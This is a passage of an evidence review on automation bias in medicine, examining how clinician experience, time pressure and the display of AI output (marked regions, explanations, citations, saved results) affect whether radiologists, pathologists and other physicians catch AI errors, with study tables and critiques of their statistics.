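Whether it helps to have the most experienced clinicians check for AI errors may depend on the kind of experience they have. Researchers use the word to mean years in practice, specialist skill in the task (such as a neuroradiologist's skill with brain scans), or familiarity with AI through training or regular use. A radiologist with 20 years in practice may rarely read brain scans and may never have used an AI tool, so a result for one kind of experience may not hold for another.

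### False aneurysms in Munich

The best evidence that experts catch AI errors comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the small study of brain scans at the Technical University of Munich. Its nine readers were three residents with at most a year of neuroradiology experience, three board-certified radiologists, and three neuroradiologists with 4 to 14 years in that specialty. A commercial AI product had wrongly marked at least one healthy artery as an aneurysm in 10 of the 20 scans.

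The researchers first showed the readers five sample cases in which the AI was right, to build their trust. When reading with AI, they looked at its marks before the original images. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often each group gave the 10 places the AI had falsely marked a rating of 1, or "unremarkable", and how often it recommended a follow-up MRI scan.

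| Readers (three per group) | Unremarkable without AI | Unremarkable with AI | Follow-up MRI without AI | Follow-up MRI with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 8 | 6 |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally sure that these arteries were healthy. The AI's false marks made the residents much less sure, and they recommended 12 more MRI scans. The neuroradiologists recommended the same total number of scans with AI as without it, although a few changes in each direction could have cancelled out.

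Each reader supplied a third of their group's ratings, so one suggestible resident or one stubborn neuroradiologist could have shifted the figures considerably. The neuroradiologists also had more years in practice and more specialist skill than the residents, so the study can't show which of the two protected them.

A radiologist who recognises a false mark may still act on it. Two of the readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

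### Why the Cologne radiologists did worse

In the Cologne mammography experiment, even radiologists with an average of 15 years' experience graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Years in practice probably don't explain why they did worse than the Munich neuroradiologists, who had worked in radiology for 8, 9 and 18 years.

Radiologists could check the AI's advice more directly in the aneurysm task than in the BI-RADS task. When the AI falsely marks an aneurysm, a neuroradiologist can follow the artery through neighbouring images to see what the marked structure is. A radiologist who doubts a suggested BI-RADS grade has to choose between neighbouring grades by judging how suspicious something looks.

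The studies also differed in the kind of error the AI made. The Munich researchers tested only false positives, and in Cologne the most experienced radiologists were also the least affected by suggestions that were too high. The Nottingham readers were experienced too, but they missed many more cancers when the AI didn't mark them. The Munich neuroradiologists might have been just as vulnerable to an unmarked aneurysm. Many of the Munich readers assumed the manufacturer had designed the product to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might miss.

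The radiologists in the Cologne study did not grade the mammograms without AI, so some of their errors may also have come from difficult mammograms rather than from the AI's advice. The Munich study had only three neuroradiologists, so it could also have missed a moderate effect on experts.

### Specialist skill in the task

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared many more specialists and non-specialists. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and each participant received two wrong suggestions. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

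| | Accepted both wrong diagnoses | Accepted one | Rejected both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 27.5% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Other physicians | 41.7% | 40.9% | 17.3% |

These figures imply that the radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

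The radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians with both right and wrong advice, so specialist skill helped. But it may not have made them more resistant to wrong advice in particular. Their accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points lower. Gaube and colleagues also did not test the physicians without advice, and they counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one.

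Specialists' mistakes may also be less dangerous when the AI misleads them. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists graded 115 tissue samples, most from the voice box, with and without AI. The AI missed invasive cancer on six slides. The pathologists missed it in 19 of their 48 AI-assisted readings of those slides, and in five of those 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer without AI.

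In those five readings, two specialists in head and neck disease chose high-grade dysplasia, a severe precancerous change. One accepted the AI's answer, and the other rejected a milder AI diagnosis. A recently certified pathologist and a non-specialist made more dangerous mistakes by following the AI in calling a cancer low-grade dysplasia or healthy tissue. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues emphasise the risk to young pathologists, but lack of specialist skill explains these few readings at least as well as youth. In 15 other readings, the AI correctly identified a cancer, but the pathologist overruled it and called the cancer high-grade dysplasia.

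### Why a firm first judgement is not enough

Experienced clinicians may resist wrong advice because they have firmer opinions. In the tumour-cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. But the experiment measured reliance on all the AI's advice, not just the wrong advice.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, published enough detail to separate responses to right and wrong advice. They asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet has changed. The endoscopists judged half of the videos first without AI and then with it. Their answers give these rates:

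| | Kept a right answer against wrong AI advice (RSR) | Gave up a wrong answer for right AI advice (RAIR) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 13 of 18 (72%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Non-experts | 37 of 52 (71%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |

The experts resisted wrong advice no better than the non-experts, and they accepted right advice less often. However, the two groups may not have differed much in skill on these videos. Without AI, the experts were 71% accurate and the non-experts, who had been in practice for an average of 10 years, were 68% accurate. It is also unclear who was counted as an expert, because the paper lists only four experts but reports more expert decisions than four people could have made in this part of the experiment.

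Knowing enough to check the AI's output should help more than having a firm opinion. The Munich neuroradiologists looked at the AI's marks first, so they had no earlier opinion to defend, but the false marks still had little effect on them. They may have recognised the harmless variants that the AI had marked. They may also have paid little attention to the AI, since they found 34 of 36 aneurysms without it and 35 with it. A better test would include correct marks on aneurysms that the neuroradiologists often miss on their own, to see whether they accept those marks while rejecting the false ones.

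### Years in practice

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers, who are training to take X-rays, with 40 qualified ones. Each participant checked three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21, for anything wrong. They answered first alone, then with the AI's heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

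| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% (+13.0 points) | 59.0% → 49.4% (−9.6 points) |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% (+14.7 points) | 68.6% → 64.3% (−4.3 points) |
| All participants | 49.2% → 62.6% (+13.4 points) | 62.3% → 57.5% (−4.8 points) |

Wrong AI advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points, more than twice the fall among qualified radiographers. But the students made only 53 final decisions on the examinations with wrong advice, so their fall amounts to about five decisions. The paper's percentages are averages across examinations. Pooling all the decisions instead gives falls of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers. The overall fall of 4.8 points is also hard to reconcile with the separate figures for the two groups, because students made more than half of the final decisions.

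The comparison of answers before and after the advice is also inexact. Participants gave their first answers on single images and their last on the whole examination, so they might have become more accurate even without AI. If so, the wrong advice did more harm than the table shows.

Two earlier results also suggest that beginners are at higher risk. In the breast imaging experiment with written cases, residents early in their training accounted for nearly all the fall in correct management. In Seoul, the physician who left in the invented splint was the least experienced.

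There is less evidence that more years of practice help after training. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate overall, but years in practice didn't predict who would accept wrong advice. More than two-thirds of the radiologists were under 35, so few had decades of experience.

### Familiarity with AI

A clinician who knows how an AI system fails can look for those failures. But a long run of correct output may lead her to trust the system more and check it less.

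Few of these experiments last long enough to test this. A radiologist in a busy hospital might see as many correct AI results in a morning as the Munich and Cologne researchers showed participants to build their trust. The endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' study had little earlier experience with AI.

Trust can also fall quickly when the AI is often wrong. Rainey and colleagues found that over three examinations, average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers.

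Knowing about AI in general is different from having used a particular product. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, physicians who said they knew more about AI were no better at rejecting wrong advice. In the Lahore trial, all the physicians had been trained to use language models, but they still did much worse when the advice contained planted errors.

### Whether the readers who lose most also gain most

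Even if inexperienced clinicians are the most easily misled by AI, they may also have the most to gain from it, which would be a reason for hospitals not to keep it from them. In Munich, the residents found 25 of 36 aneurysms without AI and all 36 with it.

Whether that gain justifies the extra MRI scans depends partly on how common aneurysms are. The Munich researchers consider an AI system with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, used in a population where 2% of people have an aneurysm. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag about 18 and falsely flag about 162. If the residents responded as they did in the experiment, they would find five or six more aneurysms and recommend about 65 more follow-up MRI scans. Whether that is worthwhile also depends on how dangerous the extra aneurysms are and what happens after the scans.

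Reviews of other imaging tasks also report larger gains from AI for inexperienced readers. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found this in several studies, but many of the experience groups had only one reader. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found it for broken bones too. These comparisons measure the overall effect of AI, so they can't show whether inexperienced readers' performance also fell the most when the AI was wrong.

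*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that AI's benefit and risk are both greatest for junior physicians. Its experiment tested only the benefit, because all the AI output was correct, and its evidence for the risk comes from Cologne. The benefit was not always larger for less specialised physicians. For small collapsed lungs, the share of cases that physicians either recognised at first or sent for a CT scan after seeing the AI's result rose by about 30 percentage points among general practitioners, residents and emergency specialists alike.

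Rainey and colleagues measured the effects of correct and wrong AI advice in the same people. Wrong advice hurt students' performance more than that of qualified radiographers, while correct advice helped students slightly less. These differences don't support a link between the two effects, but they are too small and uncertain to rule one out.

### How much individual radiologists differ

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 324 chest X-ray cases read by 140 radiologists, enough readers to examine these differences properly. For each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present. Error was the distance between that estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

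AI lowered some radiologists' average error by up to 1.4 points and raised others' by up to 1.3. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Some of the differences in AI's effect were due to chance, but after a statistical correction, the half of the radiologists who benefited more still improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit from AI between radiologists with more and fewer than about six years' experience, between chest specialists and others, or between those who had used AI tools and those who hadn't. Combining the three characteristics didn't reliably predict who would benefit either.

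This is strong evidence against using seniority to decide who should have AI, but weaker evidence about who catches its errors. The researchers compared the net effect of AI on each group across right and wrong predictions. If junior radiologists were helped more by right predictions and harmed more by wrong ones, the two differences could cancel out. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' error fell by an average of 0.7 points, but when it was more than 80 points away, their error rose by 17. Yu and colleagues don't report whether experienced radiologists were harmed less in those cases.

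Researchers can easily find a false link between low skill and large gains from AI. A radiologist who has an unlucky first attempt at a set of X-rays will probably do better on the same set next time, with or without AI. If she uses AI the second time, she will look like a weak reader whom it helped. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill and the benefit of AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more. When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the link was no longer statistically significant.

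The same problem could affect an older result in which software hurt the best readers most. The review *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes how Povyakalo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 50 readers interpreted mammograms with and without CAD, the older marking software. CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on difficult cancers by 14.5 points. If the researchers picked out the six from the same readings, some of them may just have been lucky without CAD. But the best readers also had the most room to get worse, because they could find difficult cancers that the software often missed.

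Luck also makes it hard to identify clinicians who are easily misled. Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both. The actual shares were 27.5% and 28.3%, so the test provides little evidence that some radiologists are consistently more susceptible than others. Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure how each radiologist responds to an AI system before deciding who should use it. Such a test would need far more than two wrong results per person to show who catches the system's errors.

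## What time pressure does to error detection

Many people expect clinicians in a hurry to accept more wrong advice from AI. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, for example, lists high workload, complex tasks and limited time as factors that make automation bias more likely. This expectation could mean that clinicians accept wrong advice more often, or that they end up further from the truth each time they accept it. Earlier research doesn't settle the matter. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less. Their own experiment on tumour-cell estimates tested both possibilities.

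### A ten-second countdown

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. If they overestimate it, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so they judge by eye.

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They completed one round without AI, then one with it. In each round, they judged 10 images at their own pace and 10 against a countdown.

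Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) describe the timer in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper on the same experiment. The researchers calculated that a participant needed about seven seconds to enter an estimate, but raised the limit to ten after people in a pilot test found seven too short. A bar on the screen shrank and changed colour as time ran out, and the image blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

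In the AI round, the screen showed the model's percentage and two example cells, one it had classed as tumour and one as normal. Participants could also switch on coloured dots marking the cells the model had detected. Comparing the dots with the tissue takes longer than reading a percentage. The blur covered the AI's output too, so a hurried participant could see the advice but had little time to check it.

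To measure the pull of the AI's number, the researchers used this variant of the weight of advice:

Pull = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − AI estimate| + |final estimate − first estimate|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. As with the weight of advice, a higher value means the AI had more influence.

### As many harmful switches, but larger errors

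In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, the experts started on the opposite side of the 25% threshold from the AI and then switched to its side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Of the 38 harmful switches, 19 occurred in each condition.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
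| Pull of the AI's number | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 (6.8%) | 19 of 280 (6.8%) |
| Average error after a harmful switch | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. They had too few harmful switches for their usual statistical tests, so this part of their analysis is only descriptive.

Both parts of the conclusion are uncertain. With 19 harmful switches in each condition, the true rate under time pressure could plausibly be anywhere from about half the unhurried rate to nearly double it. The difference in severity is 8.4 points, but individual errors varied so much that a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 21 points. Both calculations treat the assessments as independent, but the same people and images recur, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

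The proposed explanation for the larger errors is that hurried experts relied more on the AI. Across all assessments, the AI's pull on their estimates rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports a pull of 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it for the harmful switches alone. That increase of 0.07 is too small to account for the larger errors. If the AI's number is 50 points from the expert's first estimate, it moves the final estimate by only 3.5 points. To move it by 8.4 points, the AI's number would have to be 120 points away, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the difference probably has another source, such as the particular images on which hurried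 experts switched, or chance.

Some of the rise in pull may not be due to the AI either. The formula ignores direction, so an expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then answers 30% scores 0.25 despite moving away from the AI. If hurried estimates vary more from one attempt to the next, that variation alone would raise the score. A separate analysis that accounted for direction found a similar increase in the weight given to the AI's estimate, from 0.41 to 0.48, but the researchers don't report a test of that difference.

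How severe an error is depends on which decisions it changes. If a sample contains 15% tumour cells, estimates of 30% and 60% both wrongly put it above the 25% threshold, and the laboratory makes the same mistake. The larger error does more harm only if the estimate has another use. For example, a different genetic test might need at least 50% tumour cells, and the laboratory would wrongly accept the sample for that test only with the 60% estimate.

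### What the 7% is a share of

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where no harmful switch was possible. The experts were judging 20 images from public research collections, and no patient's care depended on their answers, so a report quoted in The Pathologist, a trade magazine, is wrong to say that the figure "represents real patients receiving wrong answers". A hospital also can't assume that its own pathologists would make a harmful switch in 7% of cases, because the rate depends on how often the AI is wrong.

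The papers don't give the number of possible harmful switches, which we would need to work out how often experts gave way to wrong advice. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the line for four of the 20 images, and the experts were right at first in 80% of the 112 assessments of those images. The 38 harmful switches would then be out of about 90 possible ones, or 42%. If the AI was wrong on 10 images, the rate would be 38 out of 224, or 17%. The researchers published the participants' answers with the 2026 paper, so others can calculate the real figure.

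The missing number also affects the comparison between conditions. Without AI, the experts' estimates were less accurate under time pressure. If more of their first answers were therefore on the wrong side of the line, they had fewer right answers to change, and 19 harmful switches would be a larger share of the possible ones. Time pressure might then have made harmful switches more frequent.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that 7% is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard and colleagues' review found in other medical specialties. Similar rates don't show that clinicians in different specialties are equally easy to mislead unless the AI systems were wrong about equally often.

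### When the expert and the AI are wrong together

The companion paper covers cases that a count of harmful switches leaves out, where the expert starts with a mistake and the AI seems to confirm it. In 216 of the 560 assessments, the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were all wrong in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five points. The number of these cases was similar with the countdown (111) and without it (105).

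The researchers concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. They had expected it to strengthen the bias. For each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's number, the final estimate was 0.65 points further from the AI's number without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it.

But anyone who always moves a fixed share of the way towards the AI's number produces the same kind of result. Someone who moves 35% of the way ends up 0.65 points from the AI's number for every point of initial distance, and someone who moves 44% ends up 0.56 points away. The fall may therefore just reflect people moving further towards the AI's number. The researchers ran a second analysis to rule out this explanation for the experiment as a whole, but did not repeat it for the two time conditions.

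### Interruptions and harder prescriptions

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) varied workload instead of time in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of requested drugs included one dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts for three patients, no alerts for three, and wrong alerts for the other three, where it missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and could look up every drug in a standard reference.

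The simpler cases had three drugs and six pieces of relevant information, and the complex ones had eight drugs and 17 pieces. In some of the simpler cases, the software interrupted students while they were looking up a drug and made them calculate a dose before they could continue.

| | Missed the dangerous drug, no alerts | Missed it, wrong alerts | Withheld the safe drug, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
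| Simple case | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple case with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex case | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts greatly increased the number of errors, but interruptions and complexity made no significant difference. If anything, interrupted students were less likely to follow the false warning, though that could be chance (p = 0.08).

This is evidence against the idea that any extra workload makes automation bias worse. It is weaker evidence about time pressure, because the researchers did not set a time limit and students could spend longer on harder cases. The high error rates in simple cases also suggest that many students weren't checking the alerts properly, so extra work couldn't have prevented many checks. It might cause more missed errors among experienced doctors who normally check, and the students had little experience with prescribing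 software.

### Hurry without wrong AI advice

Time pressure causes errors even without AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents' accuracy on obstetrics and gynaecology questions fell from 73.2% with unlimited time to 49.6% under time constraints. Language models' accuracy also fell, from 76.9% to 67.5%. A time limit shouldn't lower a language model's accuracy, so the time-limited questions may have been harder. After an adjustment for difficulty, the residents' accuracy under time constraints was 56.5%, still far below their accuracy with unlimited time. An experiment on hurried clinicians and AI therefore needs a hurried group without AI, or researchers may blame the AI for errors caused by time pressure. The pathology experiment had such a comparison, because its participants worked against the countdown in both rounds.

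Time pressure also reduces the benefit of looking things up, which is one way to catch a wrong suggestion. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions from their own knowledge and then again with a medical literature search tool. Searching raised accuracy by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure but only 10.3 points under high pressure. None of the participants received wrong AI advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have caught an AI's mistake with more time.

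*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), a non-clinical experiment, measured responses to right and wrong advice. Time pressure made participants worse at rejecting wrong advice (lower RSR) and at accepting right advice (lower RAIR). They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. The paper attributes the result to heavier reliance on the AI, but that alone would raise RAIR. The same could happen to clinicians, and measuring how much an AI's number shifts their answers on average would not reveal it.

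### When AI makes the clinician faster

Clinicians may also speed up because of the AI's output, even when nobody is hurrying them. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays during their daily work, with the AI's results visible for two months and hidden for another two. When the AI found nothing, they averaged 10.8 seconds with its result visible and 13.1 seconds with it hidden. When it found something abnormal, seeing the result made no significant difference (18.6 seconds visible, 18.4 hidden). Readers in the Nottingham experiment were also quickest on mammograms without marks.

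*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a larger difference. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Some of that gap would exist without AI, since most normal mammograms are easier to read. The chest X-ray study is more informative because it compares reading times for the same kind of AI result when it was shown to radiologists and when it was hidden.

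Radiologists therefore save time on the images where a false-negative result would be hardest to notice. Most of those images really are normal, so reading them faster may do no harm. Neither set of reading times shows whether radiologists missed more disease when they read faster.

### Drafted messages and notes

No experiment appears to have varied the time clinicians had for reviewing AI-drafted replies or notes that contained known errors. In the NYU Langone experiment, for instance, every resident had three minutes to edit each hospital summary, so the results can't show the effect of a longer or shorter limit.

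Instead, we have clinicians' accounts of being short of time. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health in Connecticut, says that the expectation of greater efficiency may increase clinicians' workload and leave them less protected time to review AI-drafted notes. Radiologists and pathologists interviewed for *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* also worried about limited time to assess cases and write reports. These accounts are good evidence that clinicians feel rushed, but they don't measure how often clinicians miss AI errors.

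Time pressure could well matter more for drafts than it did for tumour-cell estimates, because a hurried physician can send a draft unchanged, while the pathologists still had to enter their own estimates. In the cataract experiment, nearly all the time saved seemed to come from drafts that surgeons left unchanged. A realistic test would vary how many drafts a physician has to clear in an hour, since clinical time pressure usually comes from the volume of work rather than a countdown on each case.

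## How the display of AI output changes what is caught

Hospitals can usually change what a screen shows more easily than they can give clinicians more time. Researchers have tried to make wrong output easier to recognise or reject by adding marks or explanations, citing the sources behind an answer, telling clinicians that nobody will keep the AI's result, and having clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer. There is little evidence that any of these changes works, and some features that help clinicians accept right answers may also make wrong ones more persuasive.

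### Boxes and example images

An AI system can explain its reading of a chest X-ray by marking the region that led to it or by showing a typical X-ray of the disease it suggests. The mark should help a radiologist reject a false positive, because she can inspect one spot instead of the whole image. The typical X-ray should let her compare the patient's X-ray with a clear case of the disease.

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland randomly assigned 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, three-quarters of them residents, to see either boxes or example images with diagnoses from a simulated AI. Each physician opened eight chest X-rays, then saw the AI's diagnosis for each and could accept, edit or reject it. The diagnosis was wrong for two of the eight X-rays, chosen at random. The results were published in *Radiology*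 in 2024.

| | Box around the region | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right when the advice was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Final diagnosis right when the advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the other kind of explanation. When it was wrong, about three-quarters of the final diagnoses were wrong in both groups, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance. Physicians with boxes did worse on four of the eight X-rays and better on the other four.

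The researchers also measured how quickly physicians moved towards or away from the AI's diagnosis. They call this "simple trust" and describe it as reliance without verification. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they warn that boxes could increase over-reliance. But the measure rises whenever people agree faster, and physicians may have checked the boxes just as carefully in less time, because looking at a box is quicker than comparing two X-rays. They ended up with about as many wrong diagnoses either way, so the evidence of harm from boxes is weak.

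Every physician in this experiment saw an explanation, and none recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether boxes or examples helped anyone catch an error. Jabbour and colleagues included a group without explanations and found that heat maps made no significant difference when the model was biased. Rainey and colleagues also used heat maps but showed them to everyone.

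*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports a more favourable result for radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% when the AI explained its output and 79.1% when it didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.1 to 8.3 points.

Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is their sensitivity, specificity must have risen from about 68% to 77%, and the explanations would have reduced false alarms without helping radiologists find more lesions. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how many of the avoided false alarms began as AI errors.

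### Boxes and missed lung cancers

In a small experiment reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists overlooked fewer of the AI's missed cancers when the AI drew boxes on other X-rays, even though a box can't mark a cancer that the AI has missed.

Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, four times at least a month apart. Each time, they said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first round. In the other three, a simulated AI labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal", and an experimenter also read the label aloud. The labels were the same in all three rounds and were wrong for four patients with cancer and eight without.

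In one round, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would be saved, and in another that they would not be. In the last round, the experimenter again said the results would be saved, and a box outlined the suspicious region on every X-ray labelled abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who hadn't fully believed the cover story, leaving five.

| Round | Missed cancers the AI labelled normal | Unnecessary CT scans where the AI wrongly labelled the X-ray abnormal |
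|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results not saved, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results saved, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the AI's results included boxes, the radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had labelled normal, compared with 33.0% when the results were saved without boxes (p = 0.04). None of those cancers had a box, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, so they could search the unmarked X-rays more carefully.

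The order of the rounds could also explain the difference, because the round with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the X-rays for the fourth time. By then they may have recognised some of the X-rays or become more willing to disagree with an AI system. The difference between 33.0% and 20.7% also amounts to just two or three readings, since five radiologists and four cancers give only 20 in total.

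Unnecessary scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5% with boxes, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). This fits poorly with the usual argument for marking regions, which is that boxes should be most useful for false positives. When the AI was right, boxes did help the radiologists find more of the cancers.

### Whether anyone keeps the AI's result

A radiologist who overrules an AI warning and is wrong may have to explain her decision in court. If the patient's file contains no record of the warning, she may feel freer to disagree. Two of the Munich readers had legal worries of this kind.

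This pressure should mainly increase false alarms, because ignoring a saved "Abnormal" is riskier for a radiologist than overriding a saved "Normal". Ordering a scan after the AI has labelled an X-ray normal is the cautious choice, so the saved label gives the radiologist little legal reason not to order one.

Bernstein and colleagues' results are only just compatible with this. When the radiologists believed that the AI's results would not be saved, unnecessary scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03), a difference of about two readings out of 40. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, a difference of about one reading out of 20, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The order of the rounds is less of a problem here, because three radiologists started with the round in which results were saved and two started with the other.

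The radiologists also knew that they were in a study and could not be sued. Real legal risk might make a saved result influence radiologists much more than it did in the experiment, or it might make little difference to those who already order scans whenever they are in doubt. Even without AI, these five wanted a CT scan in about half of the readings of the eight patients without cancer, perhaps because the experimenter had told them that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75.

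A hospital that deletes AI results also can't find out later how often the AI was wrong or how often its radiologists followed the errors. For instance, researchers could trace errors through Stanford's replies to patients only because the hospital kept the AI's drafts. A separate log outside the patient's file might preserve that information, but a court might still be able to demand it.

### Reasons in words

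When a language model gives reasons for its answer, a physician can check each one against the patient's findings, which should make a wrong answer easier to catch if one of the reasons is visibly false. But a language model can also write fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Bokov and colleagues describe an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

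The format of the reasons may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats on 101 US radiologists with almost 14 years' experience on average. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

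*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports that radiologists were most accurate, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, even though physicians use such lists every day. One possible reason is that a list makes several answers look plausible, while step-by-step reasoning lets the reader find where the model went wrong.

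### Cited sources

A citation should be easier to check than other explanations, because it points the physician to the passage behind an answer and she can judge whether that passage supports it. Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the most relevant passages to a language model, and shows which passages the model used.

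Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI system, and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time (RAIR). When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right at first kept their answer 64.6% of the time (RSR), so they gave up a right answer about one time in three.

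How they responded depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported the answer:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
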